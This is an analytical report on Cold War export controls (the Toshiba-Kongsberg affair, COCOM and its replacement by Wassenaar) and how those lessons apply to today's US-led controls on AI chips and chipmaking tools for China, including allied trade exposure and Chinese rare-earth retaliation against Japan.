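One Pentagon official estimated that the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development. The United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion over 15 to 20 years to recover its advantage. By another estimate, modifying American detection equipment could cost more than $10 billion. Senator Jesse Helms claimed that NATO used to be able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them from only 10.

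The Japanese government disputed the American view of the damage, with some justification. Most of the damage figures came from officials and senators who were demanding penalties. The Soviet navy had also introduced quieter submarines in the late 1970s, before the first machine arrived. American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines had made the submarine propellers, then decided that those machines were for aircraft carriers and that the five-axis machines from the 1984 sale had made the submarine propellers.

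The machines probably helped the Soviet navy, since Soviet buyers went to a lot of trouble to get them. But nobody has shown that this one set of purchases caused nearly all of the navy's improvement, as the largest estimates assume.

### Who punished whom

The Japanese government acted within a month of the newspaper story. Toshiba Machine's president and three other executives resigned, and police arrested two employees. Toshiba's chairman and president also resigned, although no evidence showed that the parent company knew of the sale. In July the trade minister, Hajime Tamura, flew to Washington to apologise for what he called an "unforgivable criminal act", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says* (1987).

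Members of Congress were dissatisfied, and ten of them smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn. The Senate rejected a permanent ban on both companies' products by 78 votes to 19, but approved a ban of two to five years that would have covered the parent companies as well as the subsidiaries.

The Reagan administration opposed the ban. It argued that other countries might retaliate against American firms, and that COCOM's members would be less willing to take part if the United States alone decided what counted as a breach and how to punish it. IBM, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard and other large companies lobbied against the ban because they relied on Toshiba's parts. Apple, for instance, had no other supplier for the printer in its desktop-publishing system.

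By the spring of 1988 the ban had narrowed. Time reported that congressional negotiators had agreed to stop imports from Toshiba Machine for three years but to spare Toshiba's consumer goods. The trade act that Reagan signed that August followed this pattern.

| Company | Penalty from its own government | Penalty in the American act of 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | No trade with 14 communist countries for a year | No imports or federal contracts for three years |
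| Toshiba | None | No federal contracts for three years |
| C. Itoh | No machine tools to the Soviet bloc for three months | Not named |
| Wako Koeki | A letter of reprimand | Not named |
| Kongsberg Trade | Closed down | No imports or federal contracts for three years |
| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, its parent | No further dealings with the Soviet bloc | No federal contracts for three years |

The act made exceptions for some defence goods. It did not name Forest Line, which may have started the violations, so that company escaped the American penalties. The import ban on Kongsberg Trade had little practical effect because Norway had already closed the company.

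#### The reforms

Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five and allowed the government to bar an offender from exporting for three years instead of one. It planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80 and set up a council to review exports of advanced computers, machine tools and chipmaking equipment. The Foreign Ministry gained a role in a system that the trade ministry had run alone. Japan also offered more money to COCOM and agreed to exchange teams of specialists with the United States.

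Norway charged Kongsberg Trade's manager with giving false information and began reviewing every export licence that Kongsberg had received since 1970. A proposed law would extend the time limit for prosecuting violations from two years to ten and cover services and know-how as well as goods. The government also planned to add about three people to its licensing staff of six.

In March 1988 a senior American official told The Christian Science Monitor that Japan had "a much better system than existed before". The administration had a motive for praising Japan, because it was trying to talk Congress out of penalties. Still, Japan had added staff and introduced longer prison sentences, and these changes went further than anything the Battle Act seems to have produced.

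It is harder to say which pressure caused them. Wrubel argued that Japan and Norway should punish their own firms and that the United States should step in only if they were too lenient. Much of the reform came before the American law. But Japan's penalties began 25 days after the story became public, and if the letter to COCOM was genuine, the committee had by then known about the sale for more than a year. Without the publicity and the anger in Congress, the Japanese government might well have handled the matter more quietly.

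### Trade penalties instead of abandonment

Washington does not seem to have told any ally in either dispute that it would lose American protection. The nearest thing to a threat is in Reagan's diary. On 21 December 1981, during the meetings about Poland, he wrote that the United States should tell its NATO allies to join in sanctions "or risk an estrangement from us" (Reagan 1981). When they refused, he punished some of their companies but left American troops where they were.

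*Costs of Withdrawing Army Troops from Europe* (Slatkin, 1982), a Congressional Budget Office memo, estimated the cost of bringing home between 5,000 and 70,000 of the 205,000 American soldiers in Europe. A Senate subcommittee had asked for the figures for a review of defence commitments. The memo came out in June 1982, the month Reagan extended the pipeline ban, and the timing may have made European governments nervous. But the memo dealt with budgets and trade balances, and nobody appears to have used it as a threat over the pipeline.

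More recent presidents have been less careful to keep disputes with allies separate from military commitments to them. NOTUS's *Trump’s Surprise Germany Troop Withdrawal Sets Up Showdown With Congress* describes President Trump's 2026 decision to withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany amid friction with Berlin over the war with Iran.

Military cooperation between the United States and Japan became closer after the Toshiba sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Ends Pacific Tour, Cites Japan’s Assurances on Safeguarding Technology* reports that Weinberger and Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone met in June 1987 and agreed to strengthen their defences against submarines under the two countries' security treaty. If the sale had made Soviet submarines harder to find, the United States needed Japan's help in finding them more than before. Serious breaches will often have this effect, because a sale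 that strengthens an adversary also makes the ally more valuable. The protector's threat to abandon the ally is then least believable when the protector would most want to use it.

Norway's case came closer to affecting the military relationship. Kongsberg was developing its Penguin anti-ship missile for the US Navy, and one House bill would have barred the Pentagon from buying it. Losing that contract could also have cost Kongsberg sales in Australia, Canada and Spain. Losing these sales would have seriously hurt the company, but it would not have changed the American promise to defend Norway.

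Trade penalties share some advantages of the lesser punishments discussed earlier, and a government can aim them at the company responsible. They can also be large enough to deter. At the listed price, four MBP-110s brought in at most $20 million. Toshiba's American business was worth about $2.3 billion a year, so even a 1 percent chance of losing it for one year would have outweighed the price of the machines.

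Toshiba Machine sold them anyway, probably because in 1981 the risk of such a penalty seemed zero. The American business also belonged mainly to the parent company, which says it did not know about the sales. Penalizing the parent gives it a reason to watch its subsidiaries, and several Japanese companies did set up internal checks after 1987. Such a penalty also punishes people who did nothing wrong, which is why Wrubel objected to it.

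This kind of pressure works only on companies that need the American market. Apart from its missile, Kongsberg sold almost nothing in the United States. It also works badly on companies that Americans cannot do without, as the lobbying for Toshiba showed. ASML would be an even harder target, because American chipmakers cannot buy equivalents of its best machines elsewhere.

The legal basis for punishment also mattered. In the pipeline case, Washington claimed authority over foreign factories because they used American designs, and European governments ordered their firms to disregard the claim. Toshiba Machine's exports contained no American technology, so American re-export rules did not apply. Congress instead closed part of the American market, which it had the authority to do and allied governments could not override.

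But the biggest difference between the cases was probably whether the allies had agreed to the rule. Japan and Norway accepted that selling these machines was wrong, so their governments eventually punished their own companies. The Europeans thought selling turbines was legitimate, and American penalties did not change their minds. This fits the pattern of the 1950s, except that in 1987 the threat of a penalty made governments enforce a shared rule much better than before.

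### What leaked

The Toshiba sale was part of a very large Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T for this purpose, and by the early 1980s about 1,000 of its officers were working on it worldwide. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that about 60 of them were based in the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 in the embassy in Tokyo. They bribed officials, placed agents in companies and set up dummy firms. Neutral countries such as Sweden, Austria and Switzerland were useful for diverting goods.

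Chip production was a particular target. American and West German firms helped the Soviet Union build its most advanced semiconductor plant. In March 1988, anonymous congressional sources claimed that Toshiba itself had sold Czechoslovakia a complete chip factory in 1979 and East Germany a more advanced assembly line in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. The sources described the legality of the Czechoslovak deal only as questionable. If the claims were true, both deals would have helped the Soviet bloc's computing more than a shipment of finished chips.

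In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, gave the most quoted figure for the leakage. He said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western items that the Soviet Union possessed. This figure covers only what the Soviet Union got, not what it wanted and didn't get, so it doesn't show that the controls failed, although people often take it that way. If COCOM had blocked every legal sale of military value, spies would have accounted for close to 100 percent of the total, even if that total was tiny.

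The 75 percent figure shows that the Soviet Union relied heavily on its intelligence services for this technology. But it also includes items that intelligence officers collected openly, so it doesn't measure theft or smuggling either. And it counts every item equally, so a manual counts the same as a milling machine.

### What the controls achieved

Two American estimates express the effect as a lead in years. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export-control work, credited controls on electronics with contributing to an American lead of about two to five years. He was judging a policy he had helped run. He also didn't say how much of the lead was due to the controls, so their share could be anything from most of it to very little.

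The Pentagon later estimated that Soviet acquisition had reduced the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. This estimate had better evidence behind it because it drew on the Farewell documents, papers from a Soviet source inside the KGB's Directorate T. But a list of what the KGB collected cannot show how much it sped up Soviet engineers' work. The Pentagon, which was campaigning for tighter controls, attributed the whole change to acquisition. This assumes that the Soviet chip industry would not have narrowed the gap on its own in ten years.

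The two estimates don't fit together well. If the lead shrank steadily from about 11 years in 1975 to 5 in 1985, it should have been around 9 years in 1978, roughly twice the top of Mountain's range. The estimates may cover different things, since Mountain's was for electronics in general and a country can be further behind in mass production than in its best laboratory. Either way, it would be unwise to subtract one from the other, or to quote either as the number of years COCOM gained.

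The British economist Philip Hanson judged the embargo more favourably in 1981. He concluded that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay their development. Hanson had no export-control budget to protect, but he wrote before the CIA's 1982 figures and the Farewell material showed how much was getting through, and before the Toshiba Machine case became known.

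Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, goes further and credits export controls with a "critical role" in the West's victory. Their effect is difficult to separate from that of the weak Soviet economy, which often struggled to use the technology it did obtain.

The later evidence is fairly consistent with Hanson's more cautious claim. The leaks were large, but a buyer who has to work through spies and dummy companies usually gets a machine later than one who can order it openly, and may get it without spare parts or training. The propeller machines were so useful partly because they came with both. Toshiba Machine's customers had a five-year service contract and foreign engineers to install the equipment, support that the KGB could not have stolen.

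## How China differs from the Soviet Union as a target

China is a harder target for export controls than the Soviet Union was, though not in every respect or for every ally. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that COCOM had better conditions than the current controls on China and still struggled. Trade figures from 2025 and 2026 support this for South Korea, but the argument fits Germany and Taiwan less well.

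| | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Nearly all COCOM members belonged to alliances formed against it | No common alliance against it, and suppliers disagree about the danger |
| Trade | At most 10% of COCOM members' trade, counting the whole Warsaw Pact | 27% of Taiwan's exports, 25% of South Korea's and 5% of Germany's |
| Retaliation | Sold Western Europe some fuel, timber and grain | Mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, and has over 90% of later production stages |
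| Absorption of technology | 4–6 years behind in microelectronics in the mid-1980s, by the Pentagon's estimate | Making 5-nanometre chips by 2025, when the most advanced were 3-nanometre |

### Who feels threatened

COCOM's members feared the Soviet Union to different degrees, but crises over Berlin and Cuba repeatedly showed them that they might have to fight it. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools today have had no such shared experience with China.

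Japan comes closest to the old pattern. It has a territorial dispute and a long history of conflict with China, and it has been building up its forces and moving closer to Washington. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japanese forces could become involved in a war over Taiwan. China demanded a retraction and Takaichi refused. By June 2026 diplomatic contact between the two countries had almost stopped, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026).

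Taiwan is in the most danger, since China claims the island and might invade it. Even so, *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Taiwan and South Korea both worry about antagonising China, Chinese economic retaliation, and being drawn into a war between China and the United States. Taipei can see China as a threat and still fear provoking it, because a government within range of Chinese missiles has more to lose from a provocation than one in Washington.

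South Korea's main military worry is North Korea, so its American security guarantee is mostly about that threat rather than China. Its economic stake in China has also grown very quickly over the past year.

The Netherlands and Germany are far from China and face no direct military threat from it. NATO has become more concerned about China in recent years, but mainly because China supports Russia, which is much closer. This gives both countries an indirect reason to restrict China's access to technology, and that reason could weaken if the war in Ukraine ended. Something similar happened in the 1950s, when most of COCOM's members dropped their stricter export control list for China within about four years of the Korean armistice.

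These differences matter because allies have mostly enforced the controls they believed in.

### How much trade is at stake

According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Rankings like this can mislead, because a country with many trading partners may do only a small share of its trade with the largest.

| Supplier | What the figures cover | China's share | American share |
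|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Exports in 2025 (China includes Hong Kong) | 26.6% | 30.9% |
| South Korea | Exports in November 2026 | 25.2% | 21.6% |
| Germany | Exports and imports in 2025 | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Germany | Exports in 2025 | 5.2% | 9.4% |

Germany is the best example. Its trade with China came to €251.8 billion in 2025, more than with any other country, according to Destatis' *China is Germany's most important trading partner once again in 2025* (2026). But Germany exported €1,562.9 billion of goods worldwide that year and imported €1,362.5 billion, according to osna.fm's *Germany's Exports Jump 4% in December 2025*. China's share of the total was therefore about 8.6 percent, below the 10 percent ceiling for the Warsaw Pact.

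Germany also buys about twice as much from China as it sells there. According to DW, its imports from China were €170.6 billion in 2025 and its exports were €81.3 billion, 9.7 percent less than in 2024. In 2026 even Austria and Switzerland have bought more German goods than China has. Vincent Stamer, an economist at Commerzbank quoted by Gulf Times, sees this as a sign that China is catching up technologically and needs Western suppliers less. German exporters therefore have less to lose in China than they used to, but German factories could still suffer if China withheld supplies.

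South Korea is moving in the opposite direction. Its exports to China reached $30.62 billion in November 2026, up 154.3 percent from a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026). These figures imply that China's share of South Korean exports rose from about 20 percent to about 25 percent in twelve months.

Chips account for most of this. They made up more than half of South Korea's exports to China in October, judging by the figures in Zhang (2026), *South Korea's exports to China surge 133.6% in October*. Asking South Korea to restrict chip sales would therefore mean asking it to restrict the main source of its export boom. But the figures cover all chips, so they overstate what controls on AI chips alone would cost.

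The share of Taiwan's exports going to China and Hong Kong fell from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 31.7 percent in 2024, according to Taipei Times (2025). It fell again to 26.6 percent in 2025, when the United States became Taiwan's biggest export market for the first time in 26 years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's exports, imports, trade surplus smash records in 2025* (2026). Taiwan's sales to China still rose 13.2 percent that year, but its sales of AI and data-centre equipment, much of it to Americans, rose far more. A threat to close the American market is therefore more serious for Taiwan than it was in 2020, whatever happens to the defence relationship.

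Some companies depend on China more than their national economies do. In 2024 ASML made more than a third of its sales there and Tokyo Electron more than 40 percent, partly because Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling machines in case of further restrictions. The chairman of SK Hynix said of giving up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover." Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also own factories in China, which they could not easily move.

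Cold War trade had the same pattern on a smaller scale. The pipeline contracts were a tiny part of West German trade, but AEG-Telefunken's survival might have depended on them. But the companies with the most to lose now include those whose products the controls cover.

### How China can retaliate

The Soviet Union had few ways to punish a U.S. ally for enforcing COCOM's lists. It could have stopped selling Western Europe timber and grain in the 1950s, or gas in the 1980s, but it badly needed the money or machinery it got in return. China can hurt an ally's manufacturers by withholding small amounts of material, and it loses little by doing so.

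China's controls work through licences too. If officials refuse or delay a licence, a Japanese company that makes magnets or cutting tools uses up its stocks and looks for scrap or another supplier. If it finds too little, the car or machine factory it supplies also runs short.

Such rules can affect an ally even when China's dispute is with the United States. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales to the United States of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and optical equipment. It also barred companies in other countries from passing Chinese supplies on to American customers. China suspended the ban in November 2025 during a trade truce. It has also warned South Korean firms that they may lose access to Chinese rare earths if they use them in equipment for American military contractors.

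Rare earths are a group of metals with magnetic and other properties that are hard to replace. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven of them to all countries, and Japan's supply of Chinese magnets collapsed the next month.

#### The pressure on Japan

China turned these controls on Japan after Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan. It effectively blocked exports of yttrium, one of the seven, in November 2025. In January 2026 it tightened its rules on dual-use goods for Japan without saying which items they covered (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). On 29 June it banned dual-use exports to 20 Japanese entities and put another 20 on a watch list, according to *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (Yan, 2026).

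The effects show up in trade data. The Straits Times reported in June that Chinese exports to Japan of some forms of tungsten, which toolmakers use, had been zero since January. China had last exported dysprosium or terbium, used in magnets for electric cars, to Japan in October 2025.

Japanese customs figures are slightly less extreme. In the first half of 2026, Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell 82 percent to 13 tons, and its yttrium imports fell 74 percent to 204 tons. *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports these figures, but its first line wrongly states that all rare-earth imports fell by more than 80 percent. Shipments of light rare earths, which China's export controls do not cover, have continued.

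Naumova (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that by October yttrium cost $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150 to $1,175 outside it, and that Japan's stocks would last only a few months. At the higher price, the 204 tons that Japan imported in the first half of the year would cost about $235 million, rather than less than $2 million at the Chinese price. Japan can afford that, but the greater danger is that companies cannot get enough yttrium at any price. Japanese officials and traders warned that a shortage could disrupt the production of cars, weapons and chips within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026).

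Japanese companies have found some ways around the shortage. Mitsubishi Materials, which processes tungsten, now gets about 70 percent of its raw material from recycling. Japanese metal companies expanded recycling after China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. The current curbs are less severe than those of 2010, according to the Straits Times. But Sugiyama and Suzuki (2026) report in *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* that company filings from the summer of 2026 show the shortage beginning to affect the broader economy.

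None of this was punishment for Japan's chip controls. The Chinese foreign ministry said in October that the aim was to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). The episode therefore shows how much China can hurt an ally (*r* in the earlier model), but not how likely China is to do so over chip controls.

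The dispute also shows that China's pressure has limits. As of June, Takaichi had not retracted her remarks, although businesses were calling for a diplomatic solution. Japan may have held firm because the dispute was about its security. A government might give way sooner if it could save its car industry just by approving a few more sales of chipmaking tools.

Even the United States has loosened some export controls on China. In August 2025 President Trump allowed China to buy Nvidia's H20 AI chip and American chip-design software, both of which his administration had restricted that spring. He reportedly did so in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. An ally with a smaller economy and no comparable technology to trade would find it harder to resist the same pressure.

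### What each target could do with the technology

Soviet buyers often obtained Western machines but used them poorly. Factory managers had to meet output quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment could cause them to miss one. Soviet industries also had few direct connections with one another, so a plant that needed a new component could not simply find a supplier. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes managers at one chemical plant who made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three anticlockwise turns.

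Copying also kept the Soviet Union behind. The historian Chris Miller points out that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had moved on to something better. The army got the best engineers and equipment and was fairly good at innovation, but little of what it learned reached civilian factories.

Chinese companies compete in world markets and have strong reasons to improve what they buy. China's solar industry grew through Australian research, Californian investment and government support for domestic demand. China now supplies 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and 80 percent of its lithium-ion batteries.

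Chips have been harder, but Chinese firms have also made progress on them. SMIC, China's leading foundry, could not buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it imported more of the older deep ultraviolet ones. It used these to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, and later 5-nanometre ones. The numbers label generations of chips, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2023 Huawei used one of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips in a phone that performed about as well as its American competitors.

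SMIC's method produces a much smaller proportion of working chips than TSMC achieves, and TSMC was already producing 3-nanometre chips. Huawei is trying to remove the bottleneck by developing its own lithography machines at a research centre with 30,000 employees, many of whom used to work for ASML and other leading toolmakers.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled leading American models despite being trained on fewer and less advanced chips. Nvidia lost $600 billion in market value as a result. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. That gap is much smaller than any Cold War estimate of the Soviet lag in microelectronics, though it measures a lag in AI models rather than in chips.

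*Hard Then, Harder Now* suggests that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation by forcing companies to write more efficient software. This is possible, but nobody can observe what the same companies would have done with unlimited chips. One expert it quotes estimates that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to do the work of 1,000 H100s. Making do with the weaker chips shows that a firm can cope with the controls, but not that it benefits from them. The H800 is an American design, and Chinese firms ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023 and 2024, so their early success does not show that they could manage without foreign hardware.

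China's technical skill gives allies reasons both for and against strict controls. A lithography machine that reaches a Chinese factory will probably help China more than a similar machine would have helped the Soviet Union, so each leak is more serious. But if Chinese engineers can build a substitute in a few years, an ally that gives up sales now gets a shorter delay in return.

An ally that cooperates with the controls also loses fewer future sales than it might think. If China will replace ASML's machines with its own as soon as it can, the Dutch government cannot preserve that market for long by refusing to cooperate. German exporters already seem to be losing Chinese customers, even without a broad ban on selling to them.

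### Why COCOM closed when NATO did not

The end of the Cold War is a useful test of what held COCOM together, because the threat disappeared but the alliances survived. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. At a meeting in The Hague on 16 November 1993, all 17 members agreed to close the committee.

*The Reincarnation of COCOM* (Lipson, 1999) gives several reasons for COCOM's end. Members were more worried about economic competition, and many felt that the United States had too much control over the committee. Former targets saw it as a relic of the Cold War. Perhaps most importantly, American officials had come to think that the embargo was hindering reform in Russia, including the conversion of arms factories to civilian work. Accounts differ on who initiated the decision to end it. The American delegation to the successor body traced the decision to talks between Presidents Clinton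 and Yeltsin in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded it.

#### Two years without a replacement

The members planned to have a new organisation ready by the time COCOM closed on 31 March 1994, but they missed that date by more than two years. In the meantime each government applied the old lists at its own discretion, and some people called the period "NoCom".

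The main obstacle was Russia, which had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The United States wanted Russia to give up these sales before joining, and at a meeting in December 1994 it reportedly pressed to start without Russia. European governments thought an arrangement without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. They and Japan were less concerned about Iran and preferred to admit Russia first and settle the arms sales later. The United States agreed to Russian participation in June 1995.

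The first full meeting, in April 1996, also failed. Members could not agree on when a government should tell the others that it was selling something they had refused to sell. Russia wanted to report such sales after completing them, and the United States would not set up a secretariat on those terms. Russia gave way in July, and 33 states founded the Wassenaar Arrangement.

#### No target and no veto

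The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document says that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". COCOM's members could name a target because they all agreed on one. Wassenaar's members included Russia and several of its former allies, and even the Western governments disagreed about which other countries were dangerous. France and Germany resisted naming Iran and Iraq. The members settled on an informal list of four countries of concern (Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea), but China was not on it.

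Members also cannot block each other's sales, so the United States lost the veto that, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Transfer Restraint*, it had held over exports to the Soviet bloc. Lipson suggests that smaller members may have seen this loss as a success because it protected them from American domination. A veto would also have been much riskier for the West with Russia as a member, because Moscow could have used it too.

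The remaining obligation is to inform. If one member refuses to export an item and another licenses an essentially identical one within three years, the second has to tell the first within 60 days. Even this rule has caused trouble. According to one report that Lipson cites, Russia wanted to use other countries' refusals as leads for its own sales.

Changing the lists still requires agreement, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that Russia has obstructed updates as its relations with the West have worsened. Wassenaar would therefore be a poor forum for organising controls on AI chips. China is neither a member nor a target. Taiwan is not a member either, although negotiators discussed admitting it in 1994.

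#### What this says about American protection

COCOM closed even though NATO survived and every COCOM member still had a defence treaty with the United States. This suggests that American protection was not the main thing keeping allies in the committee. The evidence is imperfect, because the United States also wanted to end the embargo and had no reason to threaten allies who agreed.

The dispute over Russia and Iran is a better example. The United States wanted stricter terms than its allies did, and although it was still protecting them, that protection seems to have gained it little. The allies held out for Russian membership and the United States gave way, though Russia later made a concession on reporting its sales.

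Countries did not always need a security guarantee to cooperate either. New Zealand, which had lost its American guarantee in 1986, was one of six countries outside COCOM that cooperated with COCOM's controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement's chronology lists New Zealand as a participant from 1994 in the talks on COCOM's successor.

### What still favours the allies

The United States and its allies and partners still hold the technology that China needs most. *Hard Then, Harder Now* acknowledges that this one condition is as favourable now as it was under COCOM. For some products it is better. Soviet buyers could get milling machines from France or Japan, but only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet machines, so the Dutch government can keep them from China on its own.

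This also means fewer governments have to agree. Five control most of the important steps, whereas COCOM had 17 members by the end. A small group is easier to bring together, although each member can do more damage by leaving.

Dependence on China may also push allies towards Washington. Japanese officials responded to the yttrium shortage by asking the United States to help persuade Beijing to relax its controls. The two countries are also trying to build a new supply chain for critical minerals, though *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026) reports that geopolitical disputes are slowing them down.

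The alliance may already be limiting what China does. The Straits Times argues that Beijing chose measures that would hurt Japan without provoking an American response. If that is right, American support helps an ally in a trade dispute as well as in a war, and an ally that left the American camp to escape Chinese pressure might face more of it.

But Japan asked for diplomacy and minerals, and a promise to fight would provide neither. Japan also has reason to wonder how hard the United States will press on its behalf, after seeing it relax chip controls to secure minerals for itself. New mines and processing plants would help more, but they take years to build. The Group of Seven, which includes Japan, has pledged to reduce its reliance on any one country for rare earths to no more than 60 percent by 2030.

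## Allied controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools since 2022

Since 2022 the United States has controlled exports of AI chips and chipmaking tools to China without a committee like COCOM. It has written its own rules, asked a few other governments to write similar ones, and applied American law to foreign companies where it saw gaps. The Netherlands and Japan went along with much of this. In late 2026 Congress was close to giving them a deadline to do more, and the Dutch government said publicly that it would not accept instructions.

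### The American rules and the deals that followed

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips or the tools for making advanced chips. It also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, which stopped American engineers from servicing machines there. The chip rules covered foreign products made with American technology, so they applied to chips TSMC made in Taiwan.

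American officials had been discussing tool controls with the Dutch and Japanese governments but imposed their own before either had agreed. COCOM's members, by contrast, normally agreed on a list before enforcing it. As a result of the early US move, American toolmakers lost Chinese sales that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still make, and have complained about it ever since.

The chip rules were also easy to design around. They applied to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing performance and the speed at which a chip exchanged data with others. Nvidia slowed the data links on its best chips and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The United States dropped the second threshold in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

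Dutch, Japanese and American officials reached an understanding on chipmaking tools in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text, and Japan and the Netherlands each wrote rules under their own laws. Neither country's rules named China. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment, with easier terms for 42 friendly countries and regions. The Dutch rules covered ASML's newer immersion lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern through a thin layer of water to print finer details.

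| In force or announced | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for advanced AI chips, the tools to make them, and American support for Chinese factories |
| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for newer immersion lithography machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Tighter chip thresholds, and American control over some older ASML machines going to advanced Chinese factories |
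| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and on foreign-made tools for named Chinese factories |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Licences for more measuring and inspection equipment |

The Dutch and Japanese governments controlled exports of listed machines. The United States also restricted sales to particular Chinese factories, which could lose access to almost everything, including spare parts and repairs. This difference still causes trouble, because a machine that was not on the Dutch list could go to a factory that no American company was allowed to supply.

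#### Buying in the gap

Japan's rules took effect 289 days after the American ones, and the Dutch rules 329 days after. Chinese chipmakers used the delay to buy tools. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, which ended a month after the Dutch rules began.

Only part of this was a rush to beat the deadline. ASML said it was filling orders that Chinese customers had placed in 2022 or earlier, and that it could do so because other customers had delayed theirs. Many of the machines were also for less advanced chips. But SMIC later made 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre chips with deep ultraviolet machines, which suggests that an imported machine can be more useful than the seller or its government expected.

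The delay came partly from asking allies to act under their own laws. Officials in The Hague and Tokyo had to draft regulations, and in the meantime Chinese buyers could learn of the planned controls from news reports.

### Waivers and exemptions

The October 2022 rules would have made it hard for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC to run their existing factories in China, so the US government gave all three permission to keep importing American equipment for a year. In October 2023 it made the permission indefinite for the two Korean companies, and TSMC later got similar terms.

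The Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would end these arrangements on 31 December. It then granted approvals for 2026 only, so the companies have to apply again each year. Washington can therefore impose a modest penalty without touching the alliance, by approving less equipment the next time. Annual approval also means that a Korean company planning a multi-year upgrade cannot be sure it will be able to finish.

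South Korea and Taiwan can only lobby for these permissions. This may suit them while the permissions are granted, but that depends on one government's view of its own interests, which changed twice in three years.

The December 2024 rules extended American control to foreign-made tools for named Chinese factories, in some cases only because a tool contained a chip made with American technology. They also gave another kind of exemption to about 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose own controls the United States considered good enough or expected to become so. South Korea and Taiwan did not receive it, although both depend heavily on American protection. Like the licensing privileges of the 1980s, this exemption went to countries with suitable export laws.

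### Whether security ties moved the allies

The timing of the 2023 deals suggests that the alliance helped bring them about, but does not prove it. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, visited the White House on 13 January, a month after adopting a defence strategy that called for much higher military spending. The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited on 17 January, and the deal on chipmaking tools followed on 27 January.

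No public document connects the deal to American protection. The Dutch trade minister at the time, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave parliament the Netherlands' own reasons for the controls: keeping Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoiding unwanted dependence on other countries, and preserving the Dutch lead in chipmaking equipment. This is only weak evidence against a link, because a government that had given in to a threat would probably not say so in a letter to parliament.

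There is better evidence that the Dutch responded to pressure on ASML. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over some of ASML's older machines because they contained American parts. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had warned allies of wider extraterritorial rules if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept supplying and servicing Chinese customers as before. That September the Dutch government began licensing the older machines itself. ASML called the change technical because it had already needed American permission for many of those sales. The Dutch regained the right to decide on these sales, but the United States had already largely settled whether to restrict them.

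Security probably mattered more in Tokyo, but because of Japan's own view of China. Japan was already rearming because of China, and it could see that selling China advanced tools was risky even without an American threat. Japan's dependence on American protection was also a reason to restrict sales, so the two motives are hard to separate.

South Korea is the most useful case because its interests conflicted. In April 2023 the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap if China banned chips from their American rival Micron. President Yoon Suk Yeol was about to visit Washington, where the two countries agreed to consult more closely on American nuclear weapons. After China restricted Micron in May, a South Korean official said the companies would decide for themselves what to sell.

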